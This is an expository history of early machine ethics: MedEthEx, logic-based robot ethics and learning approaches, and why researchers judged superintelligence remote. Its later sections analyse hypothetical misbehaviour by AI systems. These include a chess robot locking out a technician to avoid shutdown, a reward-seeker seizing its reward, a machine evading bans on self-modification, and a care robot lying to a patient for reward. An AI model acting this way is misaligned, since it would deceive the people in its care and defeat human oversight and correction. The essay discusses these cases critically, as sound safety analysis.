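The cancer patient's differences, +2, +2 and −2, satisfy rule C, so the worker should try again. Another patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Compared with trying again, accepting his refusal scores 4 points worse on harm, 4 points worse on doing good and 3 points better on autonomy. That satisfies rule A, so the worker should let him refuse.

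Anderson and colleagues translated the rules into the principle that a health care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. The principle also gave the right answer in the 14 cases that the program had not seen. This was a mild test, because there were only 18 cases in total and the right answers came from a book by two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist. In those answers, the worker accepts the refusal in the nine fully autonomous cases and two of the others, and tries again in the remaining seven.

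MedEthEx is not entirely hand-built, because it does some learning. But people chose the dilemma, the duties, the scale and the two possible actions, "accept" and "try again", so the program learns only how to rank one action above the other. It receives no information about what happened to the patient, and could not act on that information if it did. Even unlimited computing power would not give it any other actions to choose from.

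Rule B can fail outside the 18 cases. A new action could be slightly worse than the alternative at preventing harm (−1), much worse at doing good (−3) and slightly worse on autonomy (−1), and still satisfy rule B. The program would then prefer it, even though it is worse in every respect. If the program compared the same two actions in the opposite order, rule B would make it prefer the other one. Such a case can't arise when a patient refuses treatment, because there the two actions always differ by 2 or 3 points on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the space this rule covers was "somewhat speculative", and planned to correct it when a counterexample turned up. That plan is sensible for an adviser whose mistakes a doctor can catch, but poor for a machine that acts on its own verdicts and keeps meeting situations its trainers never scored.

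They intended to extend the work by hand. They would try other dilemmas with the same three duties, then add the fourth duty, justice, and then move on to other domains such as law, business and journalism, each with its own set of duties. Once experts were comfortable with the results in a domain, engineers could in principle build its ethics into machines that worked there. Starting with an adviser was cautious because people would supply the facts and make the final decision.

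In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) went further by programming the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. A doctor enters when a patient should take a medication, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much benefit the patient could lose. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each duty is satisfied or violated. It reminds the patient when the principle favors doing so, and e-mails the doctor if continued refusal could lead to harm or a considerable loss of benefit. All the learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software, and the robot then worked from a fixed principle.

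The article also describes an imagined day for a more capable version, EthEl, which fetches drinks, finds a nurse for a resident in distress and returns to its charger when its batteries run low and nothing else is pending. Unlike the self-protecting machines that Omohundro described, EthEl maintains itself only because its designers gave it a duty to do so, and a more pressing duty overrides that one.

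### Proofs of permissible conduct

Another group, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wanted stronger assurance than agreement on test cases. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) pointed out that a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave the next time. To avoid this weakness, they proposed that robots perform only actions that are provably permissible in a *deontic logic*, a logic with symbols for what an agent ought to do, may do and must not do.

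People first choose an ethical code, which can be a mixture, for instance utilitarian about doses of painkillers and stricter about mercy killing. They translate the code into formulas, then add a vocabulary for things like time, events and actions, and facts about the place where the robot works, including the hospital's floor plan. An automatic theorem prover reasons from all of this. If it can't settle a question, the robot stops and waits for people to decide. The proofs would establish that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform every relevant obligatory action, apart from ties and conflicts.

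Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated this with an intensive care unit in the year 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. Of four candidate codes, a harsh utilitarian one obliges the first robot to switch off the life support, and an extended version also obliges the second robot to delay the drug. A more humane code forbids the delay but does not cover the life support, and its extended version forbids both actions. The prover can derive the best outcome, in which both patients get their care, only with the extended humane code, so that is the code to install.

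The derivation also needs what Bringsjord and colleagues called a "natural and key assumption", that the robots meet their obligations, or at least those of an especially binding kind. If the theorem prover controls the robot, this assumption is a specification for the engineers to satisfy. If something else selects the robot's actions, such as a search for the highest score on some objective, it is uncertain whether the robot will do what it ought to do, and the proof depends on assuming that it will.

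One strength of the design is that a robot that acquires a new ability may not use it until someone can prove the action permissible. But a proof covers only what the formulas state. Suppose the code also lets the robot cancel orders at the pharmacy. Canceling the order for the painkiller would have the same effect as delaying it, but the prover will detect this only if someone has written a formula that connects the two. Careful people can think of most such connections for a robot with a handful of abilities, but a machine that searched through millions of combinations of permitted steps would find the ones they missed. The hospital example contains no such search, since the paper specifies both misdeeds in advance.

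Bringsjord and colleagues offered their method as an answer to Joy, and saw no reason why engineering could not prevent malicious robots from taking over the world. They also acknowledged the method's limits. One comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation, and it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient beforehand. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't perform it. These statements can all be true together, but in standard deontic logic they imply both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that may do whatever it can prove permissible would then be permitted to do anything. Bringsjord and colleagues were working on logics that can handle such cases, because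 people do fail in their duties and robots will have to work alongside them. They also advised against using robots in life-or-death situations for which nobody can state the governing principles in plain language.

Symbolic AI did not require designs like these. Chess programs were also written by hand, yet they searched enormous numbers of positions and found moves their programmers had not foreseen. Good's intelligence explosion needs only the ability to design machines, and if engineers can build every other skill by hand, they might build that one too. The belief in hand-built abilities therefore gave machine ethicists a reason to expect slow progress, but it did not prove that progress would stay slow. The narrower decision to treat ethics as a choice from a ready-made list did more to hide optimization pressure, because it removed the part of the machine that would have produced it.

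### The researchers who used learning

Some machine ethicists had less faith in hand-written rules. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, trained a neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its answers match a set of examples. The examples were cases of killing or letting die, with different motives and consequences, and the network then gave plausible answers for cases outside that set. His later work *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* examines how such a network internally arranges cases by similarity when it sorts them into permissible and impermissible.

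Guarini was mainly interested in a philosophical dispute over the role of principles in moral reasoning. *Particularists* such as Jonathan Dancy play down that role, and Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people can classify cases without principles. Guarini used his models to cast doubt on this, as *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* explains. He found that principles seem to matter when people revise their judgments, for instance when they need to explain what separates two similar cases. His networks learned only a narrow task. A person describes a case, and the network classifies it as "permissible" or "impermissible". Training adjusts the network to match the given verdicts, and afterwards it doesn't pursue any goal.

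Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, computer scientists at Hokkaido University in Japan, went further in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005). They wrote, "Programmers do not have to decide for their programs behaviors anymore," and said they had wanted from the start to make programs they could not fully control. Their system searched Japanese web pages to learn what people usually do, what usually follows and how people feel about it. To judge whether something is good, it counted how often the word for it appears near "liked", "loved", "disliked" and "hated", giving "loved" and "hated" 1.3 times the weight. If "beer" appears near "liked" on 100 pages, "loved" on 50, "disliked" on 20 and "hated" on 10, the ratio of good to bad is (100 + 1.3 × 50) / (20 + 1.3 × 10) = 165 / 33 = 5. The printed formula puts the dislikes on top, which would give a hated thing a high "Positiveness". This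 is presumably a slip. It is harmless in a short conference paper, but it would matter very much in a machine that acted forcefully on the number.

Rzepka and Araki also gave the system a purpose. They assumed that people do everything in order to feel good, and wanted the machine to act whenever Positiveness fell or was threatened. If its owner says he is cold, the machine checks whether being cold is bad, looks up what people usually do about it, compares that with its own abilities and proposes something. When the owner is out, it has to decide for itself. Of the designs in this section, this one is closest to the kind of system that worried Omohundro, because it has an objective and learns for itself which actions serve that objective.

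Two features limited what Rzepka and Araki's system might do. First, they planned to test it in a simulated one-room flat, as a robot with a complete list of possible actions: grasping, carrying, pouring and simple combinations of these, such as "bringing". Second, they suggested that a program could ignore any possibility that people write about too rarely. They reported about 40.9 times as much material on the web about what to do with a cut finger as about what to do when one rules the world. They expected their robot to call the emergency services if it faced an intruder, because most people would.

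The filter deserves credit despite its comic example, because it is meant to stop a machine from choosing an extreme plan, and none of the three systems described earlier has a general way to do that. It would probably not stop a very capable machine, though, because an extreme plan can consist entirely of common steps. Ruling the world is a rare topic, but earning money, making friends and renting computers are common ones. Rzepka and Araki were partly aware of this problem. Their system was supposed to rate an action by the sequence it belongs to, so that running away, neutral in itself, becomes bad as part of a robbery, but this works only for sequences that people have already described. They argued that most people behave decently without studying ethics, and that machines "imitating millions not few" might be safer than machines that obey the rules of a few experts.

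The proceedings of the 2005 symposium, AAAI (2005), also contain a paper by Wallach, Allen and Smit on bottom-up and top-down approaches. A bottom-up machine would have abilities that nobody had programmed. The field's own scheme therefore allowed for a machine that went beyond its design, but the bottom-up approach was the furthest from a working system.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, whose paper the symposium had rejected, objected to this way of building ethical machines. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that every paper on implementation except Guarini's worked with logic. This was an exaggeration, since Rzepka and Araki's statistical approach appeared in the same volume and the Andersons' utilitarian calculator does arithmetic, but his technical argument doesn't depend on that claim.

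Hibbard held that the essence of intelligence is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and repeats what brings it reward. Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so the system has to work out which actions those were. He argued that a capable mind does this by learning a model of the world in which it can trace causes and effects, and that its logic and symbols are part of that model. Ethics that programmers write directly as logic is therefore "liable to be overridden" by what the machine learns from experience.

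Whether this is right depends on how the written rule and the learner fit together. Suppose a care robot receives a reward each time a patient swallows her pills, and has a rule against deceiving her. It discovers that she takes them at once if it falsely says her daughter is on the phone asking about them. If the rule is just part of the learned model, the robot will gradually unlearn it, because lying earns the reward, and Hibbard is right. If the rule sits outside the learner and blocks forbidden actions, as in a system that requires a proof, then learning can't remove it, and "overridden" is too strong a word. But the robot still earns its reward only when she swallows the pills, so it will drift toward tactics the rule doesn't mention. It may learn to stand in front of the television until she gives in, which obeys the rule but leaves her hardly better off.

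The robot also needs a definition of which sentences count as deceiving her. A hand-written definition will miss cases, and a learned one will shift as the robot's model of the world shifts, so experience can change the rule's meaning even if its wording stays the same. Rzepka and Araki had already run into a version of this problem. Asimov's laws sounded logical to them, but they thought their robot would have trouble with the verb "harm".

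Hibbard's objection applies to the Andersons' plan to build up from prototypes such as MedEthEx to machines that learn and act for themselves. It does not show a fault in MedEthEx or the hospital example. MedEthEx has no rewards and no model of the world, and its principle does not change while a doctor is using it. The Andersons could fairly have replied that nobody knew how to build the machine Hibbard described, since he acknowledged that the learning algorithms it would need were still unknown.

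Hibbard's alternative was to put the ethics into the rewards. In the paper he submitted to the symposium, he argued that people have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them but can design the motives of intelligent machines. This answers his own objection, because the learner would then have no reason to work around its ethics. But as Muehlhauser and Helm mentioned in a note, a system whose only goal is reward may seize control of the reward itself, much as Omohundro's chess robot would raise its count of wins without playing. They doubted that such a machine could become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

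Bringsjord later shared part of the worry about rules kept separate from the rest of a machine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical control would be "dangerously brittle" at best unless engineers built it into the operating system, the software on which all other programs run. That would make a rule harder for other programs to bypass, but it would not stop a learning robot from finding the television.

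## Why dangerous superhuman machines seemed remote or unlikely

Machine ethicists may have set superintelligence aside because they did not expect it to be dangerous, or not for a very long time. If they sincerely believed this, it explains their choice of topics without reference to grants, careers or reputations. Two independent arguments supported this belief. The first was that AI was so primitive that people would have time to add ethics as machines improved. The second was that people behave badly because of how they evolved, and a designed machine has no such history.

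### Adding ethics step by step

Wallach summarized the argument about time in his 2009 editorial for Philosophy Now. He wrote that complex machines would at first work in limited contexts, where operational morality might be enough. They would need functional morality once designers could no longer predict their behavior. He left open whether machines would ever have human-like intelligence and self-awareness.

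To justify leaving superintelligence until later, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI is primitive, and present machines work only in narrow settings.
2. Machines will improve gradually, so people will notice each new level of ability before the next one arrives.
3. Designers can work out the ethics for each level when they reach it, using what they learned at the level before.
4. If they get it wrong, they will be able to repair the damage and correct the machine.

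Wallach stated the first premise outright, and it was true in 2009. He also sketched the second, but Good denied it, since a machine that designs its own successor could make the time between levels shorter than ethicists need.

The third premise has a less obvious weakness, which is that a flaw in a machine's goal may have no visible effect until the machine can exploit it. Omohundro's chess robot will appear to be simply playing chess as long as winning is the only way it can find to raise the number in its register. From its behavior at that stage, its designers would wrongly conclude that the goal was fine. The fourth premise fails at about the same point, because a machine clever enough to exploit the flaw may also be clever enough to resist correction.

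Allen was more pessimistic than Wallach about the state of the technology. In his 2011 essay, he wrote that machines capable of following moral principles seemed as remote as the word "robot" was old, which was about 90 years. Even if AI was possible, he thought, friendly AI would require "considerable scientific progress on a number of fronts". He cited dynamical systems theory, molecular neuroscience and several other fields as evidence against the idea that the mind is a digital computer. If he was right, computers would not become minds just by getting faster.

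But Allen added that the same research was improving computer simulations of intelligent agents, and that these simulations would increasingly control machines. He pointed to Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. This concession weakens his case against the singularity, because Omohundro's argument is about what a machine does. A simulation that plans and acts well enough would be as dangerous as a real mind.

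The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, replying to Allen in an online discussion of the essay, argued that a slight change in a situation can change the right response, that no rules determine how, and that nobody should be trying to build machines that follow moral principles. Allen answered that such subtle judgment isn't unique to morality, which was one reason he thought AI enthusiasts "overly optimistic" about general intelligence. He rejected an all-or-nothing view of what people could expect from current or imminent technology, and said he would need a much more detailed account of the risks before he gave up on building something limited.

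That is a good answer to Dancy, who wanted him to stop, but not to Yudkowsky or Bostrom, who wanted somebody to work on powerful machines as well. The difficulty of moral judgment may mean that a machine with all human abilities is far off, but it does not clearly favor waiting. A machine could become good at planning long before it became good at ethics, and if ethics is the hard part, there is more reason to start early.

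### What AI researchers expected

Machine ethicists who thought superintelligence was remote were not alone. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference directed by Moor, to celebrate the 1956 summer project that launched AI as a field. *AI@50 Survey*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes an informal seven-question poll of the participants. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% answered "More than 50 years" and another 41% answered "Never", so at most 18% chose anything sooner.

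The poll is weak evidence, since AI Impacts could not find out how many people took it. Muehlhauser pointed out that many of them were probably college students, and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had paid for several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend. The question also sets a very high standard, because a machine could be dangerous, or design a better machine, without simulating *every* aspect of human intelligence.

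The veterans of 1956 disagreed at the same meeting. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would still fall short of that level by then. Ray Solomonoff expected really smart machines fairly soon, and saw the danger in the power they would give individuals and governments. When Kurzweil predicted that a machine could pass the Turing test within 25 years, many in the audience disagreed. So Moor heard nearly the full range of opinion the same summer *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published its issue on machine ethics.

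In another survey, William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on converging technologies when people would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The median answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. They rated the benefit to humanity at 5.6 out of 10, which doesn't suggest that they expected the outcome to be either extremely good or disastrous.

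The most authoritative statement came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. The panel conferred by e-mail and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

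Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarized the discussions that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, but gave no dates or probabilities. They added that AI scientists openly called progress in their field "somewhat disappointing". One group of panelists suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Another group looked at such challenges, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and machines that can explain their reasoning.

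Some members of the panel wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely its different forms were, and the panel generally supported work on verifying how complex systems will behave. Still, its priorities were close to those of the machine ethicists, and it reached them separately. Wallach and Allen (2009) reproduced the list of members on their blog, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, and remarked that nobody from the machine ethics community had been there. The panel also cannot have influenced *Moral Machines*, which was already in print. The most likely explanation for the agreement is that both groups were looking at the same slow progress, although the panel also had some reason to sound confident because it hoped to reassure the public.

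Selman later recalled, in the slides for a talk titled *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt no great urgency, and that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Within about five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Much of this progress came from neural networks, which relied on ideas from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that AI researchers had not predicted the advance, and that many had moved away from neural networks.

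This counts against the second premise of the step-by-step argument, which requires people to see the next level of ability coming. Some of the best-placed people in the world met to discuss the future of AI and did not foresee a major advance only a few years away. The advance was not an intelligence explosion, and researchers did notice it when it came. But they had much less warning than a gradual approach would need if the next level were dangerous.

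Expectations looked quite different by 2012 and 2013, when Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of experts about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years, and put the chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

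The survey came too late to explain what machine ethicists did in the 2000s. It also can't be used to measure how much opinion had changed since the Dartmouth poll, because different people were answering a different question. The results of such surveys depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts warned in *AGI-09 Survey*, its page on a poll from a 2009 conference, that people who work on artificial general intelligence are experts but are probably also selected for optimism about when it will arrive.

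Even a reliable forecast would not settle whether to wait, because that depends on how long the ethical work will take. If it takes 40 years and the machine arrives in 2085, as in Bainbridge's survey, people can start in 2045. But they should have started in 2005, the year of the Andersons' symposium, if the machine arrives in 2045, the middle of the range that Müller and Bostrom found. That range is for an even chance that the machine has arrived, so a careful planner would have wanted to start sooner. Forty years is a guess, but Good is unlikely to have thought it too long, since he remarked that philosophers had already spent 2,500 years on the problem.

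### Machines without an evolutionary past

The argument about motive would be reassuring even if superhuman machines arrived soon. In 2007 the Andersons considered the worry that a machine might start out ethical and later turn unethical to gain an advantage for itself. They suspected that this fear came from experience with people, who tend to favor themselves even after a moral education. To explain why a machine might be different, they cited a 2006 conference talk by Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University.

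Dietrich made his case to general readers in *After the Humans are Gone*, which Philosophy Now printed in 2007. He explained the premises more fully in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, his chapter in the Andersons' anthology. He began with ordinary wrongdoing such as lying, theft, assault and racism, and left aside people like Hitler, whom he thought science could not explain well. In his view, evolution gave humans strong preferences for their own kin, their own group and mating, and these preferences lead them to do terrible things.

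One of Dietrich's examples is that the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed is whether the child has a stepfather. He compared this with langur monkeys, among whom a male who takes over a troop kills the previous male's infants. He thought such behavior had innate causes, so he expected little from education. He argued that people can improve morally, but only up to a limit.

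Machines need not have that limit. Dietrich believed the mind works by computation, and that researchers would therefore eventually discover its algorithms and could build machines without at least some of those responsible for bad behavior. He did not think intelligence alone would make a machine good, because plenty of intelligent people are evil. He thought the machine would also need sympathy, a conscious feeling, and that consciousness would come "for free" with human-level intelligence. Sympathy would come from what he called the *Copernican turn*, the realization that other beings are like oneself and that, since one matters, they matter too.

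Dietrich thought that human beings had failed to complete this turn in 200,000 years, but that moral machines would complete it instantly and would know that slavery was wrong as soon as they considered the idea. They would be morally superior to people, and "it follows that they wouldn't kill us", he added in parentheses. He concluded that people have a duty to build such machines and then to bring about human extinction, leaving the planet to the machines.

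The Andersons did not repeat that conclusion. They took from Dietrich the more modest point that designers could create beings without the human predisposition to behave badly, and they admitted that this might not satisfy everyone. Dietrich, too, believed that such machines were remote. He thought human-level AI was many decades, if not centuries, away, and observed that engineers could not yet duplicate a cockroach.

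Even if Dietrich was right about the origins of human wrongdoing, his argument has a gap. He held that evolution had made people moral as well as immoral, and that competition between groups can favor altruism within each group. A machine with no evolutionary past would therefore start with neither cruelty nor kindness, and somebody would have to supply the kindness. The Copernican turn is supposed to do this, but Dietrich counted sympathy as part of the turn as well as its result. A machine without sympathy could understand that people have hopes and fears and still take no interest in them. Hibbard agreed that people can design the motives of machines, but he concluded that a broad political movement was needed to regulate them.

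### Harm without a selfish motive

Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources does not depend on evolved motives, though he was not replying to Dietrich. In his talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal could be anything, and engineers could build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

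Suppose a chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it is switched off. A technician is coming to switch it off, and locking the door would give it a one in ten chance of staying on. Locking the door is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 games and leaving it open is worth none, so the robot locks it, even though its calculation includes no fear or selfishness.

The designers might give the robot some consideration for people, so that it counts locking out a technician as a loss of 500 games. The total is now 100 − 500 = −400, and the robot leaves the door alone. But a faster robot that expects to win a million games gets 100,000 − 500 = 99,500 and locks the door, although it has just as much consideration for people. This is also a difficulty for the step-by-step argument, because an ethics that passed its test at one level fails at the next, even though nobody has changed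 it. The designers could make the penalty grow with the stakes, or forbid the robot to lock doors, but they would have to see the problem before they switched on the faster robot.

Omohundro doubted that simple prohibitions would hold, such as those meant to stop a machine from rewriting itself. He argued that a machine denied access to its own code will try to get around the barrier. A machine given a revulsion against changing itself may build a second machine to do the computation it is unwilling to do.

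Omohundro treats evolution as one of the pressures that make behavior more rational. His example of irrational behavior is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off. Economic rivals can profit from such a weakness, and competing species can exploit it. Competition therefore tends to remove weaknesses, but only those that a competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to look for all its weaknesses, since wasted resources are bad for almost any goal.

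According to a theorem in economics, an agent without such weaknesses must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number based on its desirability. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to come close to behaving this way without going through natural selection. They would then pursue their goals more consistently than any animal does.

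Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He agreed with much of what Dietrich said about machines, holding that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, rivals or reputation. But he inferred from this that it might care about almost anything else, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* adds that some intermediate aims are useful for most final goals. Survival is one of them, even for a machine that does not value survival for its own sake.

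Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge that the machine might resist. People have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, he noted, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. The Andersons' reply overlooked this difference between urges and reasons. They explained why a machine might turn on people by something like an urge, which evolution had put in human beings, and reasoned that designers could leave it out. But a machine without that urge would still have a reason to turn on people.

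Omohundro and Bostrom deny that harmful self-interest needs an evolutionary origin. Dietrich could reply that the machine's goal would not be indifferent to people, since he was describing a machine with sympathy. Omohundro would have agreed that a machine with good values is possible, and he ended his talk by asking designers to include human values. But he and Dietrich disagree about what happens if the designers do a mediocre job. On Dietrich's view, they have at least removed some of the causes of bad behavior, while on Omohundro's they have built something that will protect itself and gather resources with little regard for whom it hurts.

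A different objection to Omohundro is that a program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its designers have defined. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, made this objection in a 2018 blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. A chess program searches through chess moves, and locking a door is not a chess move. The objection is correct about chess programs, and equally so about JEREMY and MedEthEx. But Omohundro was talking about a system powerful enough to model the effects of its actions in the world, and the search space of such a system includes actions like locking a door. The objection therefore gives no reason to think that such a system would be safe, and leaves open how soon anyone will be able to build one.

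### Where the field's assumptions hold

Carl Shulman, who had suggested to Omohundro the example of a machine that adopts a desire to retaliate, took the argument to machine ethicists. In October 2009, he presented a short paper with Jonsson and Tarleton at a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo. *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) identified the assumptions behind most work in the field. Machine ethicists typically considered machines with abilities between those of existing machines and those of humans. They also assumed that people would develop the designs incrementally and that the machines would operate in human society.

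Shulman and colleagues thought that these assumptions described the near future well and made the design problem much simpler. If a care robot like the Andersons' EthEl has limited abilities, a mistaken principle can do only limited harm. If people develop it incrementally, they can study its mistakes before they build the next version. If it works among people, nurses, relatives, courts and the electricity company can restrain it.

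According to Shulman and colleagues, none of this is necessarily true of machines with human-level or greater abilities. Such a machine could do far more damage with the same mistaken principle. If it helped design its successor, the successor might be running before anyone had studied the original. It also might not need people's cooperation, or might operate mostly among other machines. Dietrich's future is an extreme case, because no people would be left to notice that the designers had got the machines' morality wrong.

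Wallach could have accepted nearly all of this, because he was writing about the machines for which the assumptions hold. He and Allen wanted to wait for further technological thresholds before doing the analysis, but Shulman and colleagues wanted some of it done in advance. They based their case on how large the effects of machines with human-level abilities could be, so they did not have to claim that such machines were near.

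## What philosophers and roboticists each wanted from the field

The founders of machine ethics brought problems from their own professions. Philosophers hoped that machines would improve ethical theory, and roboticists wanted to put machines among people without injuries, lawsuits or public alarm. A philosopher could therefore accept Omohundro's whole argument and still work on pillbox robots, if they were more useful for what he wanted to find out.

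### A laboratory for ethical theory

In 2007 the Andersons gave three reasons for the field: machines could already harm people, the public might not let researchers build intelligent machines it couldn't trust, and the work might advance ethics itself. The third reason mattered a good deal to Susan Leigh Anderson. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons wrote that "the ethicist of our team" became interested largely because computers might fill a gap in Ross's theory of duties.

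They illustrated the gap with an everyday case. You have promised your elderly parents to clean out their gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend phones to say that her car has broken down, and reminds you that you owe her a favor. Ross can name the duties involved, such as keeping promises, helping others and repaying favors, but he leaves you to rank them by intuition. Intuitions differ, and people tend to emphasize the duty that suits them, so someone who hates ladders may give more weight to repaying the favor.

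A programmer can't leave the ranking to intuition and has to write down what the philosopher left vague. The Andersons liked to quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said at a 2006 conference that AI "makes philosophy honest". Allen and colleagues hoped that robotics laboratories would become "experimental centers" for ethics. They pointed out that the consequences of any action continue more or less without limit, so no computer could finish adding them up as utilitarianism seems to require. Thinking about quite modest machines thus led them to a good question about ethics, namely how a theory that no computer can follow could be enough to guide people.

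Philosophers could also use care robots to argue with one another. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* begins with aging patients who will hesitate to entrust their care to a machine. The Andersons gave their machines several duties, but the paper argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually have just one, which is to "satisfice" expected welfare, or bring about enough of it rather than as much as possible. This difference would matter even more in a superintelligence, because a machine that aims only for enough welfare has less reason to go to extremes for a little more.

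A working prototype is attractive for this kind of research because a philosopher can run it and see where its answers go wrong, which nobody could do with a superintelligence. But philosophers also test theories on imaginary cases, and Allen and colleagues opened their article with a famous one, the runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it toward one. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie is the same kind of test, but harder for utilitarianism to pass. The wish to test ethical theories therefore explains why philosophers liked small working machines, but not why they left very powerful machines out of their thought experiments.

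### Why medicine came first

The Andersons could draw on medicine for a short list of duties and many cases with agreed answers from which to generalize. Biomedical ethics developed because doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital boards had to settle real disputes. They had discussed so many cases that a consensus was beginning to form.

In 2007 the Andersons suggested that another reason for the agreement is that medicine has an ethically defensible goal, the best possible health of the patient. In business the goal may be to make as much money as possible, and a lawyer may have to serve a guilty client. In those fields ethics only limits how people pursue a goal that may not itself be defensible.

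These are sensible reasons for choosing where to build a first prototype. But when a domain already has an acceptable goal, the designer doesn't have to answer the question Bostrom considered most important, which is what the system should be for. A medical adviser's purpose is fairly clear before anyone writes code, but the designers of a superintelligence would have to choose one.

A later example shows most clearly how the method depends on agreed cases. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) asked when a car should take control from its driver. They scored each option on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. They then gave a program six cases with answers. For instance, the car should take over if the driver is wandering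 in and out of the lane on a clear road, but not if the driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital. The program produced a principle that fits all six cases. Under one of its clauses, an action is preferable if it scores at least one point better on staying in lane, however it scores on the other four duties.

Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. If the car takes control, it will return to the lane and hit the child. Taking control scores +1 on staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone scores −1. Because of this difference of 2, the lane clause favors taking control. Another clause favors any action that does at least one point better on preventing imminent harm, which here means leaving the driver alone. The principle therefore recommends both actions.

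The Andersons acknowledged that they had used relatively few cases and expected further cases to refine the principle. The fault in the lane clause would be easy to repair, because everyone knows that the car should let the driver swerve. Once somebody enters that case, the program has to narrow the clause.

This kind of repair requires someone who already knows the right answer. Ethicists have no settled cases about whether a superintelligence should prevent a war by secretly making people less aggressive, or how much it should do for animals if that leaves less for humans. If someone wrote such cases, ethicists would probably disagree about them. They would agree that a superintelligence should not turn the earth into paperclips, but almost every ethical theory implies that, so the case does little to show which principle a machine should follow.

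The Andersons hoped to extend the method. If two dilemmas have identical scores but ethicists give different answers, the description must be missing an ethically relevant feature or the scale must be too coarse. A machine could detect the contradiction and prompt the ethicists to explain how the cases differ. The Andersons thought this might settle some disputed questions, or at least show exactly what the dispute was about. But each extension still requires ethicists who are sure of their answers.

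Anderson and Anderson accepted that keeping machines out of disputed matters would mean doing without some useful machines. By this rule, nobody should turn on a superintelligence that would act in every area of life. The policy is cautious and coherent, but the people building the machine might ignore it. The Andersons had conceded in 2007 that society might be unable to stop some researchers from developing intelligent autonomous machines, and that it would then be important to have ethical principles to put into them. But their method could not supply principles for questions that lacked a consensus.

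### Whether a machine can be responsible

Philosophers had long debated what makes someone a *moral agent*, a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Many think this requires consciousness, intentions and free will. Machines could enliven the debate by raising new questions. For example, Allen and colleagues asked who is responsible if an artificial moral agent harms someone, and whether researchers should stop building such machines until they have settled who is responsible. The three disagreed about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind.

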